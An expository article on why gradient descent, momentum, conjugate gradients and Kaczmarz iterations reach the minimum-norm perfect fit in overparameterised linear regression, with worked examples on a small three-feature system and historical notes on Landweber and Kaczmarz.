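# Implicit regularisation toward minimum-norm solutions in iterative solvers for overparameterised linear regression

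## Linear regression with more features than observations

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. To predict the right dose of a drug from the activity of a patient's genes, a doctor multiplies each gene's reading by a weight and adds up the results. The standard way to find the weights is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on past patients. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss published his own version in 1809.

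For most of the history of least squares, its users had many more cases than weights. Normally, one set of weights then has the smallest error, and no set fits every case exactly. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use the gene example to illustrate the opposite situation, in which a study may record thousands of genes for far fewer patients. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the past cases with zero error, so the least-squares criterion cannot distinguish between them.

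A solver returns only one of the many weight vectors that minimise the error. If every weight starts at zero, gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest, converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, because the least-squares objective contains no term for the norm.

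Interest in linear regression with more features than observations grew with neural networks. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, recounts how statisticians long took an exact fit to noisy data as a sign of a bad estimate, yet very large networks that fit their training data exactly often predicted well. Linear regression is simple enough to analyse by hand, and it can also approximate some networks directly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out that a network whose weights barely move during training behaves approximately like a linear model with very many features.

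### Data, loss and perfect fits

Take n training examples with d features each. The data matrix X has n rows and d columns, and its row x_i holds the features of example i. The vector y holds the n labels, which are the numbers to predict, and the vector w holds the d weights. The prediction for example i is the dot product x_i · w, so Xw lists all n predictions at once. The training loss is

L(w) = ||Xw - y||^2 / 2,

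where ||v|| stands for the Euclidean norm of a vector v. The factor of one half only tidies the gradient, which is X^T (Xw - y); X^T is X with its rows and columns swapped. Squaring the errors has a statistical justification too. If the labels are a linear function of the features plus independent Gaussian noise of constant variance, the least-squares weights are the ones that make the observed labels most probable.

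Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations, X^T X w = X^T y, and every solution minimises the loss. If the columns of X are linearly independent, which requires at least as many examples as features, X^T X is invertible and there is exactly one solution. In the overparameterised case, d > n, the d-by-d matrix X^T X has rank at most n, so it is not invertible.

Consider an example with two observations and three features. Let X have rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let y = (1, 1). The rows of X^T X are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The last row is the sum of the other two, so X^T X has no inverse. The weights fit the data exactly if the first and third add up to 1 and the second and third also add up to 1. The weights (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) all meet these conditions.

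A weight vector with Xw = y is a perfect fit, or interpolating solution. If the rows of X are linearly independent, a perfect fit exists for any labels, even pure noise. The rows are usually independent when d exceeds n, and we assume this below unless stated otherwise.

### Row space, null space and the smallest perfect fit

The row space of X contains every weight vector that is a linear combination of the training inputs x_1, ..., x_n, and the null space contains every weight vector z with Xz = 0. Adding such a z to the weights changes no training prediction, so the training data do not determine the null-space component of the weights.

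The row space and the null space are perpendicular. If Xz = 0, then x_i · z = 0 for each i, so z has a zero dot product with any linear combination of the x_i. Any weight vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part. In the example, the row space is a plane, and the null space is the line through (1, 1, -1).

Now look for a perfect fit that lies in the row space. Such a vector has the form w = X^T a for some list a of n coefficients, one for each training example. Substituting into Xw = y gives X X^T a = y. The matrix X X^T is only n by n, and it has an inverse, because a^T X X^T a = ||X^T a||^2 is positive for every nonzero a when the rows are independent. So there is exactly one such a, and exactly one perfect fit in the row space:

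w+ = X^T (X X^T)^-1 y.

Every other perfect fit differs from this one by a null-space vector. If Xw = y and Xw+ = y, subtracting gives X(w - w+) = 0, so w = w+ + z with z in the null space. Conversely, any such sum is a perfect fit. Because w+ and z are perpendicular, the Pythagorean theorem gives

||w+ + z||^2 = ||w+||^2 + ||z||^2.

The right-hand side is smallest only when z = 0, so w+ is the unique perfect fit with the smallest norm. Sutherland (2023), in *Implicit Regularization*, uses the same split to prove a slightly more general result, that the perfect fit nearest to any given point w_1 is w+ plus the null-space part of w_1. The minimum-norm solution is the case w_1 = 0.

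For the example, X X^T has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, -1/3) and (-1/3, 2/3). Applied to y = (1, 1), the inverse gives a = (1/3, 1/3), so w+ is one third of the first input plus one third of the second, which is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The full set of perfect fits is the line

(1/3, 1/3, 2/3) + c (1, 1, -1),

with c any real number. The squared norm along this line is 2/3 + 3c^2, so the minimum is 2/3, at c = 0. The sparse solution (0, 0, 1) sits at c = -1/3 with squared norm 1, and (1, 1, 0) sits at c = 2/3 with squared norm 2. The minimum-norm solution has no zero weights here. It spreads the work over all three features, because squaring penalises one large weight more than several small ones. With the labels y = (1, 2) the same calculation gives a = (0, 1) and w+ = (0, 1, 1), which is just the second training input.

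### Singular values and the pseudoinverse

The formula for w+ hides how sensitive the answer is to the labels. The singular value decomposition brings this out. It writes X as a sum of n simple pieces,

X = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + ... + s_n u_n v_n^T,

in which the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of labels, the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of weights, and the singular values s_i are positive numbers in decreasing order. Each piece has a plain reading: X turns v_i into u_i and stretches it by s_i. The vectors v_1, ..., v_n span the row space.

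The Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse of X runs each piece backwards, turning u_i into v_i and dividing by s_i. When applied to the labels it gives

w+ = (u_1 · y / s_1) v_1 + ... + (u_n · y / s_n) v_n.

Bandeira and colleagues derive this from the decomposition and show that it also covers dependent rows, where X X^T has no inverse. Keeping only the pieces with positive singular values then gives the weight vector of smallest norm that minimises the loss, whether or not the minimum loss is zero.

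In the example, s_1 = √3 and s_2 = 1, with v_1 proportional to (1, 1, 2) and v_2 proportional to (1, -1, 0). The labels (1, 1) are a multiple of u_1, so w+ is a multiple of v_1. The labels (1, 2) have components along both u_1 and u_2, so w+ = (1/2, 1/2, 1) + (-1/2, 1/2, 0), where the first term is a multiple of v_1 and the second is a multiple of v_2.

Because w+ divides by s_i, small singular values make it sensitive to label errors. An error of 0.1 in the labels along u_i shifts the weights by 0.1/s_i, which is 10 when s_i = 0.01. So w+ can have a large norm even though it has the smallest norm of all perfect fits.

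### Ridge regression and its limit

The classical cure for unstable weights is ridge regression, which numerical analysts call Tikhonov regularisation. It minimises

||Xw - y||^2 + λ ||w||^2,

where the penalty λ > 0 sets the price of large weights. The minimiser is unique even when d exceeds n, and it has a closed form,

w_λ = X^T (X X^T + λ I)^-1 y,

with I the identity matrix. In terms of the singular value decomposition, ridge regression replaces each factor 1/s_i in w+ by s_i / (s_i^2 + λ). That amounts to multiplying the ith component of w+ by s_i^2 / (s_i^2 + λ), which is close to 1 where s_i^2 is much larger than λ and close to 0 where it is much smaller. Directions with small singular values shrink most, and those are the ones where w+ is least stable.

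In the example with y = (1, 1), the ridge solution is (1, 1, 2)/(3 + λ). At λ = 1 that is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which predicts 3/4 for both training examples instead of 1. At λ = 0.01 the predictions are about 0.997. With y = (1, 2) and λ = 1, the solution is (1/8, 5/8, 3/4), which is not a multiple of (0, 1, 1) because the components along v_1 and v_2 shrink by different factors, 3/4 and 1/2.

As λ goes to zero, s_i / (s_i^2 + λ) goes to 1/s_i, so w_λ goes to w+. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, obtains this limit from the closed form. The limit also follows without matrix algebra. Because w+ fits perfectly, the ridge objective at w+ equals λ||w+||^2, and since w_λ minimises the objective, its value at w_λ is at most that. Therefore ||w_λ|| never exceeds ||w+||, and the squared training error of w_λ is at most λ||w+||^2. As λ shrinks, the error goes to zero while the norm stays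 at most ||w+||, and w+ is the only perfect fit with a norm that small.

Hastie and colleagues therefore call w+ the "ridgeless" estimator. It is the limit of the ridge solution as λ decreases to zero. When λ is exactly zero, the objective is plain least squares, and every point on the line of perfect fits minimises it.

### What the choice changes on new data

All perfect fits make the same predictions on the training data, since Xz = 0 for every z in the null space. For a new input x_0, the prediction is x_0 · w+ plus x_0 · z, so all perfect fits agree only if x_0 lies in the row space. In the example, every perfect fit predicts 2 for the input (1, 1, 2), which is the sum of the two training inputs. For the input (1, 0, 0), the prediction is 1/3 + c. The minimum-norm solution predicts 1/3, while the perfect fits (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) predict 0 and 1, respectively.

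To compare predictors one needs a model of where new data come from. The usual one supposes true weights w* such that each label equals x · w* plus noise with mean zero and variance σ^2, and features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The expected squared error of the weights w on a new example is then

σ^2 + (w - w*)^T Σ (w - w*).

No predictor can remove the noise term σ^2. The rest of the expected squared error is the excess risk, the amount by which the error exceeds that of the best linear predictor, which here is w*.

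Suppose the three features in the example are uncorrelated with variance 1, so that excess risk is the squared distance ||w - w*||^2, and the labels (1, 1) contain no noise. If w* = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), the minimum-norm solution has zero excess risk. If w* = (0, 0, 1), its excess risk is 1/3, and if w* = (1, 1, 0), it is 4/3. All three candidates for w* produce the same training data, so an analyst could not use those data to determine which is correct. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, treat this as a textbook case of underdetermination, in which any rule for choosing among the perfect fits amounts to an assumption about which weights are plausible.

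For the minimum-norm solution, that assumption depends on the units of measurement. If the third feature is recorded in units ten times smaller, its column in X becomes (10, 10). The available predictors are the same as before, because a weight ten times smaller cancels the change. But the minimum-norm solution is now (1, 1, 20)/201, and its prediction for the input (1, 0, 0) drops from 1/3 to about 0.005. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that any argument that low-norm solutions predict well has to be about low norm in one particular parametrisation. They know of no theorem that provides such an argument for individual models without further assumptions about the problem. One can calculate how well w+ does for given Σ and w*, and the answer varies a good deal.

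### Two meanings of implicit regularisation

Zhao defines implicit regularisation as the preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training algorithm, starting point, parameterisation and training path when the objective contains no penalty. Zhao warns that this preference does not guarantee good predictions.

Claims about the endpoint describe the perfect fit that a solver reaches if it runs for ever, such as the claim that gradient descent from zero converges to w+. Claims about the path describe the weights after a finite number of steps, before the fit is perfect. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the two literatures in this way. It traces work on limit points to the study of boosting and maximum-margin classifiers, and early stopping to a practical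 trick against overfitting in neural networks. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the excess risk of gradient descent with that of ridge regression. Its result is about the path because the stopping time plays the role of the ridge penalty.

One step of gradient descent on the example shows how early stopping differs from ridge regression. Starting from zero with y = (1, 1) and a step size of 1/4, the first step gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which is the ridge solution for λ = 1. The match is exact only because these labels involve a single singular direction. With y = (1, 2), the same step gives (1/4, 1/2, 3/4), which is close to the ridge solution (1/8, 5/8, 3/4) but not equal to it. In both cases, the weights after one step have a smaller norm than w+ and do not fit the labels exactly. With further steps, the norm approaches that of w+ and the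 error approaches zero.

Following earlier work by Belkin and others on kernel machines, Sterkenburg and colleagues use "regularisation" only for methods that give up some fit to the training data, and "inductive bias" for whatever selects among perfect fits. On that usage, stopping early counts as regularisation but converging to w+ does not. Most of the literature calls both "implicit regularisation", but the distinction matters in practice because gradient descent run to convergence has the full 1/s_i sensitivity to label noise, however closely its early weights resembled a ridge solution.

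## Why gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution

Gradient descent on the training loss ||Xw - y||^2 / 2 repeats a single update,

w_(t+1) = w_t - η X^T (X w_t - y),

where η is the step size and t counts the iterations. The vector X w_t - y holds the residuals, the amounts by which the current predictions miss the n labels. Multiplying it by X^T adds up the training inputs x_1, ..., x_n, each weighted by its own residual. Every step therefore changes the weights by a linear combination of the training inputs.

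### The null-space part stays where it started

Each update is a combination of the training inputs, so it lies in the row space, which is perpendicular to the null space. It therefore leaves the null-space part of the weights unchanged. If the weights start at zero, their null-space part stays zero. The only perfect fit with no null-space part is w+, so if the iterations reach a perfect fit, they reach w+. The proof in *Implicit Regularization I* (Liang and Shi, 2022) uses the same facts. It proves convergence using the convexity of the loss, which guarantees that gradient descent with small enough steps finds a global minimum.

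The argument holds for any loss that reaches its minimum only where the prediction equals the label, not just squared error, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. For example, the gradient of the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors, is still a combination of the training inputs, with different coefficients. The logistic loss used in classification has no finite minimiser when a linear rule separates the classes, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges.

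The step size does not affect the endpoint, as long as the iterations converge. The choice of examples in each step does not affect it either, since an update computed from a few random rows is still a linear combination of inputs. But the updates must contain only gradients. Sutherland points out that when random noise is added to a step, the part of that noise in the null space remains until later noise happens to cancel it.

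### How fast the row-space part converges

The row-space argument identifies the only possible limit. To show that the iterations get there, subtract w+ from both sides of the update. Since Xw+ = y, the residual X w_t - y equals X(w_t - w+), and so

w_(t+1) - w+ = (I - η X^T X)(w_t - w+).

The singular vectors satisfy X^T X v_i = s_i^2 v_i. Each step therefore multiplies the error along v_i by 1 - η s_i^2. Along a null-space vector X^T X gives zero, so the factor there is 1 and the error never changes. Starting from zero, the weights after t steps are

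w_t = Σ_i (1 - (1 - η s_i^2)^t) (u_i · y / s_i) v_i.

The error along v_i vanishes if its factor lies strictly between -1 and 1. The factor is always below 1, because η and s_i^2 are positive, and it is above -1 when η < 2/s_i^2. The largest singular value gives the tightest limit, so the condition for convergence from every start is

η < 2/s_1^2.

With a larger step, any error along v_1 changes sign and grows at every iteration. One can choose a safe step without knowing the singular values, because s_1^2 is at most the sum of the squared entries of X.

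Let ρ be the largest of the numbers |1 - η s_i^2|. Then ||w_t - w+|| is at most ρ^t ||w+||. Numerical analysts call this a linear rate, since the number of correct digits grows in proportion to t. Sutherland shows that the linear rate holds even though the overparameterised loss lacks strong convexity, the textbook condition for it. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction, whereas this one is flat along the null space. The weights never move along the flat directions, so only the curvature inside the row space affects the rate.

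Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, work out the best constant step for a quadratic with two directions, and the same reasoning applies here. The best step is 2/(s_1^2 + s_n^2), which gives ρ = (κ - 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = s_1^2/s_n^2. At κ = 100, ρ is about 0.98, so each further correct digit takes roughly 115 steps.

When s_n is tiny, ρ is so close to 1 that the linear rate guarantees almost no progress per iteration. Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, proves that for steps below 1/s_1^2, the squared training error after t iterations from zero is at most ||w+||^2/(ηt), regardless of s_n. The training error can therefore become small while the weights are still far from w+ along the directions with the smallest singular values.

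Batra (2025), in *Gradient Flow Implicitly Regularizes to the Minimum-Norm Solution in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, proves this convergence for gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights follow a smooth curve whose velocity is the negative gradient, and the error along v_i decays exponentially at rate s_i^2, with no condition on the step size.

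### The example, step by step

The matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) has s_1^2 = 3 and s_2^2 = 1, so η must be below 2/3. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the error along v_1 by 0.7 and the error along v_2 by 0.9.

For y = (1, 1), both residuals at the start are -1, and the first update adds 0.1 times each input. This gives the weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.2), which predict 0.3 for both examples. The residuals are now -0.7, so the second update adds 0.07 times each input and gives (0.17, 0.17, 0.34). The minimum-norm solution (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) lies entirely along v_1, so the pattern continues as

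w_t = (1 - 0.7^t) w+.

After 13 steps, the weights are within 1% of w+. With η = 0.7, slightly above the limit for convergence, the factor is -1.1, so the predictions for both examples move further from 1 at each step (2.1, -0.21, 2.33 and so on).

The labels y = (1, 2) involve both singular directions, and the weights after t steps are

(1 - 0.7^t)(1/2, 1/2, 1) + (1 - 0.9^t)(-1/2, 1/2, 0).

The term along v_1 again needs 13 steps to come within 1% of its final value, but the term along v_2 needs 44.

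### Starting from somewhere other than zero

For a general start w_0, the row-space part still converges to w+ and the null-space part stays put. The limit is therefore

w+ plus the null-space part of w_0.

By the result of Sutherland's in the previous section, this is the perfect fit closest to w_0 in Euclidean distance.

Start the example from (1, 1, -1), with y = (1, 1) and η = 0.1 as before. This vector lies in the null space, so the initial predictions are 0 for both examples, just as they are for zero weights. The residuals are the same, the updates are the same, and

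w_t = (1, 1, -1) + (1 - 0.7^t)(1/3, 1/3, 2/3).

The limit is (4/3, 4/3, -1/3). It fits both labels exactly, but its squared norm is 11/3, compared with 2/3 for w+. For the new input (1, 0, 0) it predicts 4/3, while w+ predicts 1/3. The training loss is 0.49^t in both runs, so it does not distinguish them.

Gradient descent can thus reach any perfect fit if it starts at a point with the right null-space component, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes. In *Neural Network Approximation*, DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) describe how a random start fixes the component that the data do not determine, which gradient descent then leaves unchanged. They count this as a form of implicit regularisation because training at least does not make that component larger.

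A small random start can be too far from zero to ignore. If each of the d weights has mean zero and variance τ^2, the null-space part of the start has an expected squared norm of (d - n)τ^2. With 10,100 features, 100 examples and τ = 0.01, this is 1, which may well be larger than ||w+||^2.

### Momentum and conjugate gradients

Momentum methods add part of the previous step to the current one. Polyak's heavy-ball method uses

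w_(t+1) = w_t - η ∇L(w_t) + β (w_t - w_(t-1)),

where β is between 0 and 1. Petersen and Zech expand this recursion and find that each step is a weighted sum of all the past gradients, with weights 1, β, β^2 and so on going back in time. A sum of vectors in the row space is in the row space. Nesterov's method evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights, but the gradient is a combination of training inputs wherever one evaluates it. Gunasekar and colleagues cover both methods with one general update and conclude that from a zero start they converge, if they converge, to w+. Other starts keep their null-space part too, provided that the momentum term is zero at the first step.

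Momentum improves the guaranteed convergence rate. For strongly convex losses, Petersen and Zech give a guaranteed factor per step of 1 - 1/κ for plain gradient descent and 1 - 1/√κ for Nesterov's method. At κ = 10,000 the factors are 0.9999 and 0.99. The comparison applies here because the least-squares loss is strongly convex on the row space. Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, find that the accelerated iterates also become sensitive to noise in the data sooner, which matters for early stopping.

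The conjugate gradient method, which chooses both its directions and its step lengths from the data, also ends at w+. When it is applied to the normal equations, its first direction is the negative gradient X^T (y - X w_0). Each later direction is the new negative gradient plus a multiple of the previous direction, so every direction lies in the row space. Hayami (2018), in *Convergence of the Conjugate Gradient Method on Singular Systems*, splits the algorithm into row-space and null-space parts. The null-space part stays fixed, and the row-space part is ordinary conjugate gradients on an invertible system. In exact arithmetic, the method therefore finishes in at most rank(X) steps.

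For the example with y = (1, 2), the first conjugate gradient step from zero gives (14, 28, 42)/41, or about (0.34, 0.68, 1.02). The second gives exactly (0, 1, 1).

### Kernel regression and its two parameterisations

Kernel regression replaces each input x with a feature vector φ(x), possibly infinitely long, and fits the linear model f(x) = w · φ(x). A kernel function k(x, x') returns the dot product φ(x) · φ(x') without computing either feature vector. If the rows of X are φ(x_1), ..., φ(x_n), then X X^T is the n-by-n kernel matrix K, whose entries are k(x_i, x_j).

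The row-space argument is what makes gradient descent possible here. From a zero start every iterate has the form w_t = X^T a_t, so a computer needs to store only the n coefficients a_t, which obey

a_(t+1) = a_t - η (K a_t - y).

If K is invertible, the coefficients a_i converge to the entries of K^-1 y. The function f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x_i, x) is then the perfect fit with the smallest norm ||w||, where ||w||^2 = a^T K a. Each step requires one multiplication by K and no matrix inversion, which *The general regularisation scheme applied to conditional density estimation* (2026) counts as an advantage over ridge regression. From a nonzero start, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to the initial function in the same norm. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) applies this result to linearised neural networks, whose initial function is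 rarely zero.

Gradient descent on ||Ka - y||^2 / 2 as a function of the coefficients a, often called the dual coefficients, is a different algorithm from gradient descent on the weights. Its gradient is K(Ka - y), which has an extra factor of K. *Mind the spikes* (2023) distinguishes differentiating with respect to the function from differentiating with respect to the coefficients. To get the plain update Ka - y from the coefficients, one has to weight the squared error by K^-1, as *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (2023) shows.

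The extra K turns the factor 1 - η s_i^2 into 1 - η s_i^4. In the example, with the ordinary dot product as the kernel and η = 0.1, the factors change from 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.9, so after one step on the coefficients the strong direction is 90% complete and the weak one is 10% complete. For y = (1, 2), that step gives the weights (0.4, 0.5, 0.9), whereas one step on the weights themselves gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.3).

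Sutherland cautions that gradient descent on the coefficients a, where w = X^T a, may give a different solution from descent on w. If K is invertible and both start from zero, only their paths differ. *The Directional Bias Helps Stochastic Gradient Descent to Generalize in Kernel Regression* (2022) points out that K^-1 y is the unique minimiser when K is invertible, so any algorithm that minimises this objective ends with the same function. From a nonzero start, the endpoints can differ. Weights of the form X^T a have no null-space part, so descent on a reaches w+ from any start, while descent on w keeps the null-space part of its starting point.

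The endpoints also differ when there are more coefficients than examples. In the running example, suppose w is a combination of the two training inputs and the extra vector (1, 0, 0), with three coefficients a. For y = (1, 1), gradient descent on the coefficients from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest ||a||, which gives the weights (5, 5, 9)/14. These fit both labels but are not w+. Updating the coefficients instead of w multiplies each gradient with respect to w by a fixed matrix, which moves the weights out of the row space.

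### Landweber's iteration

These ideas are much older than their use in machine learning. Landweber (1951), in *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, a University of Maryland dissertation, proposed the same update to calculate the flow around elongated bodies. In a Fredholm equation of the first kind, the unknown is a function, and only weighted integrals of it are known. On a grid, the equation becomes a linear system Xw = y. Clason traces the basic iteration further back, to Lewis Fry Richardson.

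Landweber proved convergence for data that have an exact solution. For other data, as Clason quotes him, he wrote only that the sequence "may give useful successive approximations". These equations are ill-posed, so tiny errors in y can change the solution enormously. Their singular values approach zero with no smallest one, so there is no linear rate of convergence. Noisy data may have no exact solution with a finite norm, in which case the iterates diverge. Researchers on inverse problems therefore chose the number of iterations carefully. But a regression with finitely many examples and independent rows has a positive s_n and an exact fit for any labels, so the iterations always converge.

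The theory was well developed by the 1970s. Hayami credits Kammerer and Nashed with proving in 1972, for infinite-dimensional problems, that conjugate gradients reach the minimum-norm solution. Strand's *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974) analysed the convergence of a more general form of Landweber's update. According to Pagliana and Rosasco, researchers on inverse problems call the subject iterative regularisation. The earliest neural-network work that Gunasekar and colleagues cite for implicit bias is from 2015. Landweber's method is still in use under that name, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026) uses it as the basis for a method of estimating uncertainty.

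### Noise in the labels

Gradient descent fits noise as exactly as it fits signal. Write the labels as y = Xw* + ε, where ε is the noise. Along v_i the weights converge to

u_i · y / s_i = v_i · w* + u_i · ε / s_i,

and at each step the factor 1 - η s_i^2 acts on both terms alike. The update contains only the sum of signal and noise, so it cannot treat them differently. In the limit the predictions match the noisy labels to the last digit.

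Suppose the true weights in the example are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so that the noiseless labels are (1, 1), and a recording error changes the second label to 2. Gradient descent from zero then converges to (0, 1, 1). If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, these weights have an excess risk of 2/3, the same as the zero weights from which training started.

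## Kaczmarz and stochastic gradient descent: fitting one equation at a time

Gradient descent uses the whole dataset at each step, because every residual enters the gradient. The row-space argument only requires each update to be a linear combination of training inputs, so a multiple of one input is enough. A solver that uses a single example per step therefore also ends at w+, if it starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit. Stefan Kaczmarz published the oldest such solver in 1937.

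### Projecting onto one equation

A regression dataset gives n equations, x_i · w = y_i, one for each example. The weight vectors that satisfy one equation form a hyperplane, which is an ordinary plane when there are three features. Kaczmarz's method picks an equation, moves the weights to the nearest point on its hyperplane, and then does the same with another equation.

The shortest path to a hyperplane runs perpendicular to it, and x_i is the perpendicular direction. The new weights therefore have the form w_t + c x_i. Substituting this into equation i gives x_i · w_t + c ||x_i||^2 = y_i, which determines c, and the update is

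w_(t+1) = w_t + ((y_i - x_i · w_t) / ||x_i||^2) x_i.

The step fits example i exactly, whatever that does to the other examples.

In the running example with y = (1, 1), both inputs have squared norm 2, so each step adds half the residual times the input. Starting from zero and alternating between the two examples gives:

| Step | Example used | Weights | Predictions | Squared distance to w+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
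| 0 | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1 and 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2 | (1/2, 1/4, 3/4) | 5/4 and 1 | 1/24 |
| 3 | 1 | (3/8, 1/4, 5/8) | 1 and 7/8 | 1/96 |

Step 2 fits the second example but spoils the fit to the first. Step 3 fits the first again and introduces a smaller error on the second. Each step divides the squared distance to w+ = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) by four. After a step on example 1, the remaining error w_t - w+ is perpendicular to x_1. The two inputs are 60 degrees apart, so projecting this error onto the other plane halves its length, since cos 60° = 1/2. The first step also has this factor, but because w+ makes an angle of 30 degrees with each input. If the solver used the same example twice in a row, the second step would change nothing because the residual would already be zero.

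### The order of the rows

The solver may go through the examples in order, shuffle them, or draw them at random, since the row-space argument does not depend on the order. But it must keep returning to every example. If it used only example 1, it would stop at (1/2, 0, 1/2), the minimum-norm solution of that single equation.

The projection also offers a different route to the same endpoint. Let w' be any perfect fit. Both w_(t+1) and w' lie on the hyperplane of equation i, and the step from w_t to w_(t+1) is perpendicular to it. The Pythagorean theorem gives

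||w_(t+1) - w'||^2 = ||w_t - w'||^2 - ||w_(t+1) - w_t||^2.

The amount subtracted is the same for every w', so each step reduces the squared distance to every perfect fit equally. The perfect fit nearest at the start therefore stays nearest throughout, and if the weights converge to a perfect fit, it must be that one. In the example, the first step lowers the squared distance to w+ from 2/3 to 1/6 and the squared distance to the sparse solution (0, 0, 1) from 1 to 1/2, a drop of 1/2 in each case.

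From a nonzero starting point, the limit is w+ plus the starting point's null-space component, as for gradient descent. Randomised coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, lacks this property because its steps leave the row space.

### From a three-page note to the first medical scanner

Kaczmarz proved convergence only for systems with as many equations as unknowns and a unique solution. Sznajder (2015) recounts in *Kaczmarz Algorithm Revisited* that the German-language paper went almost unnoticed for more than a decade, until a few numerical analysts returned to the method from 1948. In 1970 Gordon, Bender and Herman rediscovered it for reconstructing images from projections and named it the algebraic reconstruction technique. Each X-ray reading measures the total density along one line through the body, which gives one linear equation for the densities in the image. The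 first medical scanner, in 1972, used the method.

Tanabe (1971), in *Projection method for solving a singular system of linear equations and its applications*, showed that the method also works for singular systems, where the solution is not unique, as in overparameterised regression, and that it yields a generalised inverse of the matrix. Popa (2017), in *Convergence rates for Kaczmarz-type algorithms*, restates the theorem for full sweeps through the rows. For any consistent system (one with at least one exact solution) and any starting point, the sweeps converge to a solution with the same null-space component as the starting point.

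Popa also proves a linear rate for full sweeps. The rate per sweep is the largest factor by which the product of all the projections can scale the length of a vector in the row space, and it is always below 1. In the example it is 1/2, because a sweep may start on the first plane, where the first step changes nothing. From the second sweep on, both steps move the iterate, and each sweep cuts the distance to w+ by a factor of 4.

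This factor is hard to calculate for a large matrix, and it depends on the order of the rows. If two consecutive rows are nearly identical, the second step makes almost no progress. The usual measures of how difficult a linear system is, such as the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, do not depend on row order. Experiments had suggested that the method often converged faster with the rows in random order than in the given order, but for a long time nobody could prove a convergence rate for random order.

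### Random rows and a provable rate

Strohmer and Vershynin, in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*, found a way to choose rows that makes the average progress easy to calculate. At each step, the solver draws row i with probability ||x_i||^2 / ||X||_F^2. Here ||X||_F^2 is the sum of all the squared entries of X, which equals both the sum of the squared row norms and the sum of the squared singular values. Their theorem bounds the expected squared distance to the solution after t steps by

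(1 - s_min^2 / ||X||_F^2)^t

times the squared distance at the start, where s_min is the smallest singular value.

The proof takes a few lines. Write e_t = w_t - w+ for the error. The Kaczmarz step removes the component of e_t along x_i, so

||e_(t+1)||^2 = ||e_t||^2 - (x_i · e_t)^2 / ||x_i||^2.

Now average over the random row. The probability of row i contains ||x_i||^2, which cancels the denominator, and the expected reduction is

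Σ_i (x_i · e_t)^2 / ||X||_F^2 = ||X e_t||^2 / ||X||_F^2.

Since ||X e_t||^2 is at least s_min^2 ||e_t||^2, each step removes on average at least a fraction s_min^2 / ||X||_F^2 of the squared error. The rows are drawn independently, so after t steps the expected squared error is at most (1 - s_min^2 / ||X||_F^2)^t times its initial value.

Strohmer and Vershynin assumed at least as many equations as unknowns and a unique solution. When d is greater than n, the last inequality fails for null-space vectors. Zouzias and Freris (2013), in *Randomized Extended Kaczmarz for Solving Least Squares*, remove these assumptions by starting the iteration in the row space. The error e_t then stays in the row space, where X scales the length of every vector by at least its smallest nonzero singular value. The theorem holds with that value as s_min, and the iterates converge to w+.

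Bandeira and colleagues state the theorem with the smallest nonzero singular value and with w+ as the limit, but omit the condition on the starting point w_0. The theorem as stated fails from w_0 = (1, 1, -1), which lies in the null space of the example matrix, because the squared distance to w+ never falls below 3. Bergou, Boucherouite and colleagues (2025), in *Where Have All the Kaczmarz Iterates Gone?*, give a version that covers any start by measuring the distance to the sum of w+ and the null-space part of w_0.

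In the example, ||X||_F^2 = 4 and s_min^2 = 1, so the theorem guarantees a factor of 3/4 per step. The labels (1, -1) attain this bound on the first step, because w+ = (1, -1, 0) lies along the weak direction v_2 and a step on either row lowers the squared error from 2 to 3/2. With y = (1, 1) the solver does better. From the second step on, it draws the same row as before half the time, which leaves the error unchanged, and otherwise it divides the squared error by 4, so the expected factor is 5/8. Strohmer and Vershynin construct systems in which the bound holds with equality at every step, so the theorem cannot be improved in general. The guarantee is weak when s_min is small. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026), for example, gives slower rates that do not depend on the condition number.

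In overparameterised regression with independent rows, the random method has to read every example at least once to fit them all, because the label of an unread example could be anything. Strohmer and Vershynin stress that the method needs only a small random part of the equations when a system has far more equations than unknowns. That advantage does not carry over, because it depends on the remaining equations being redundant.

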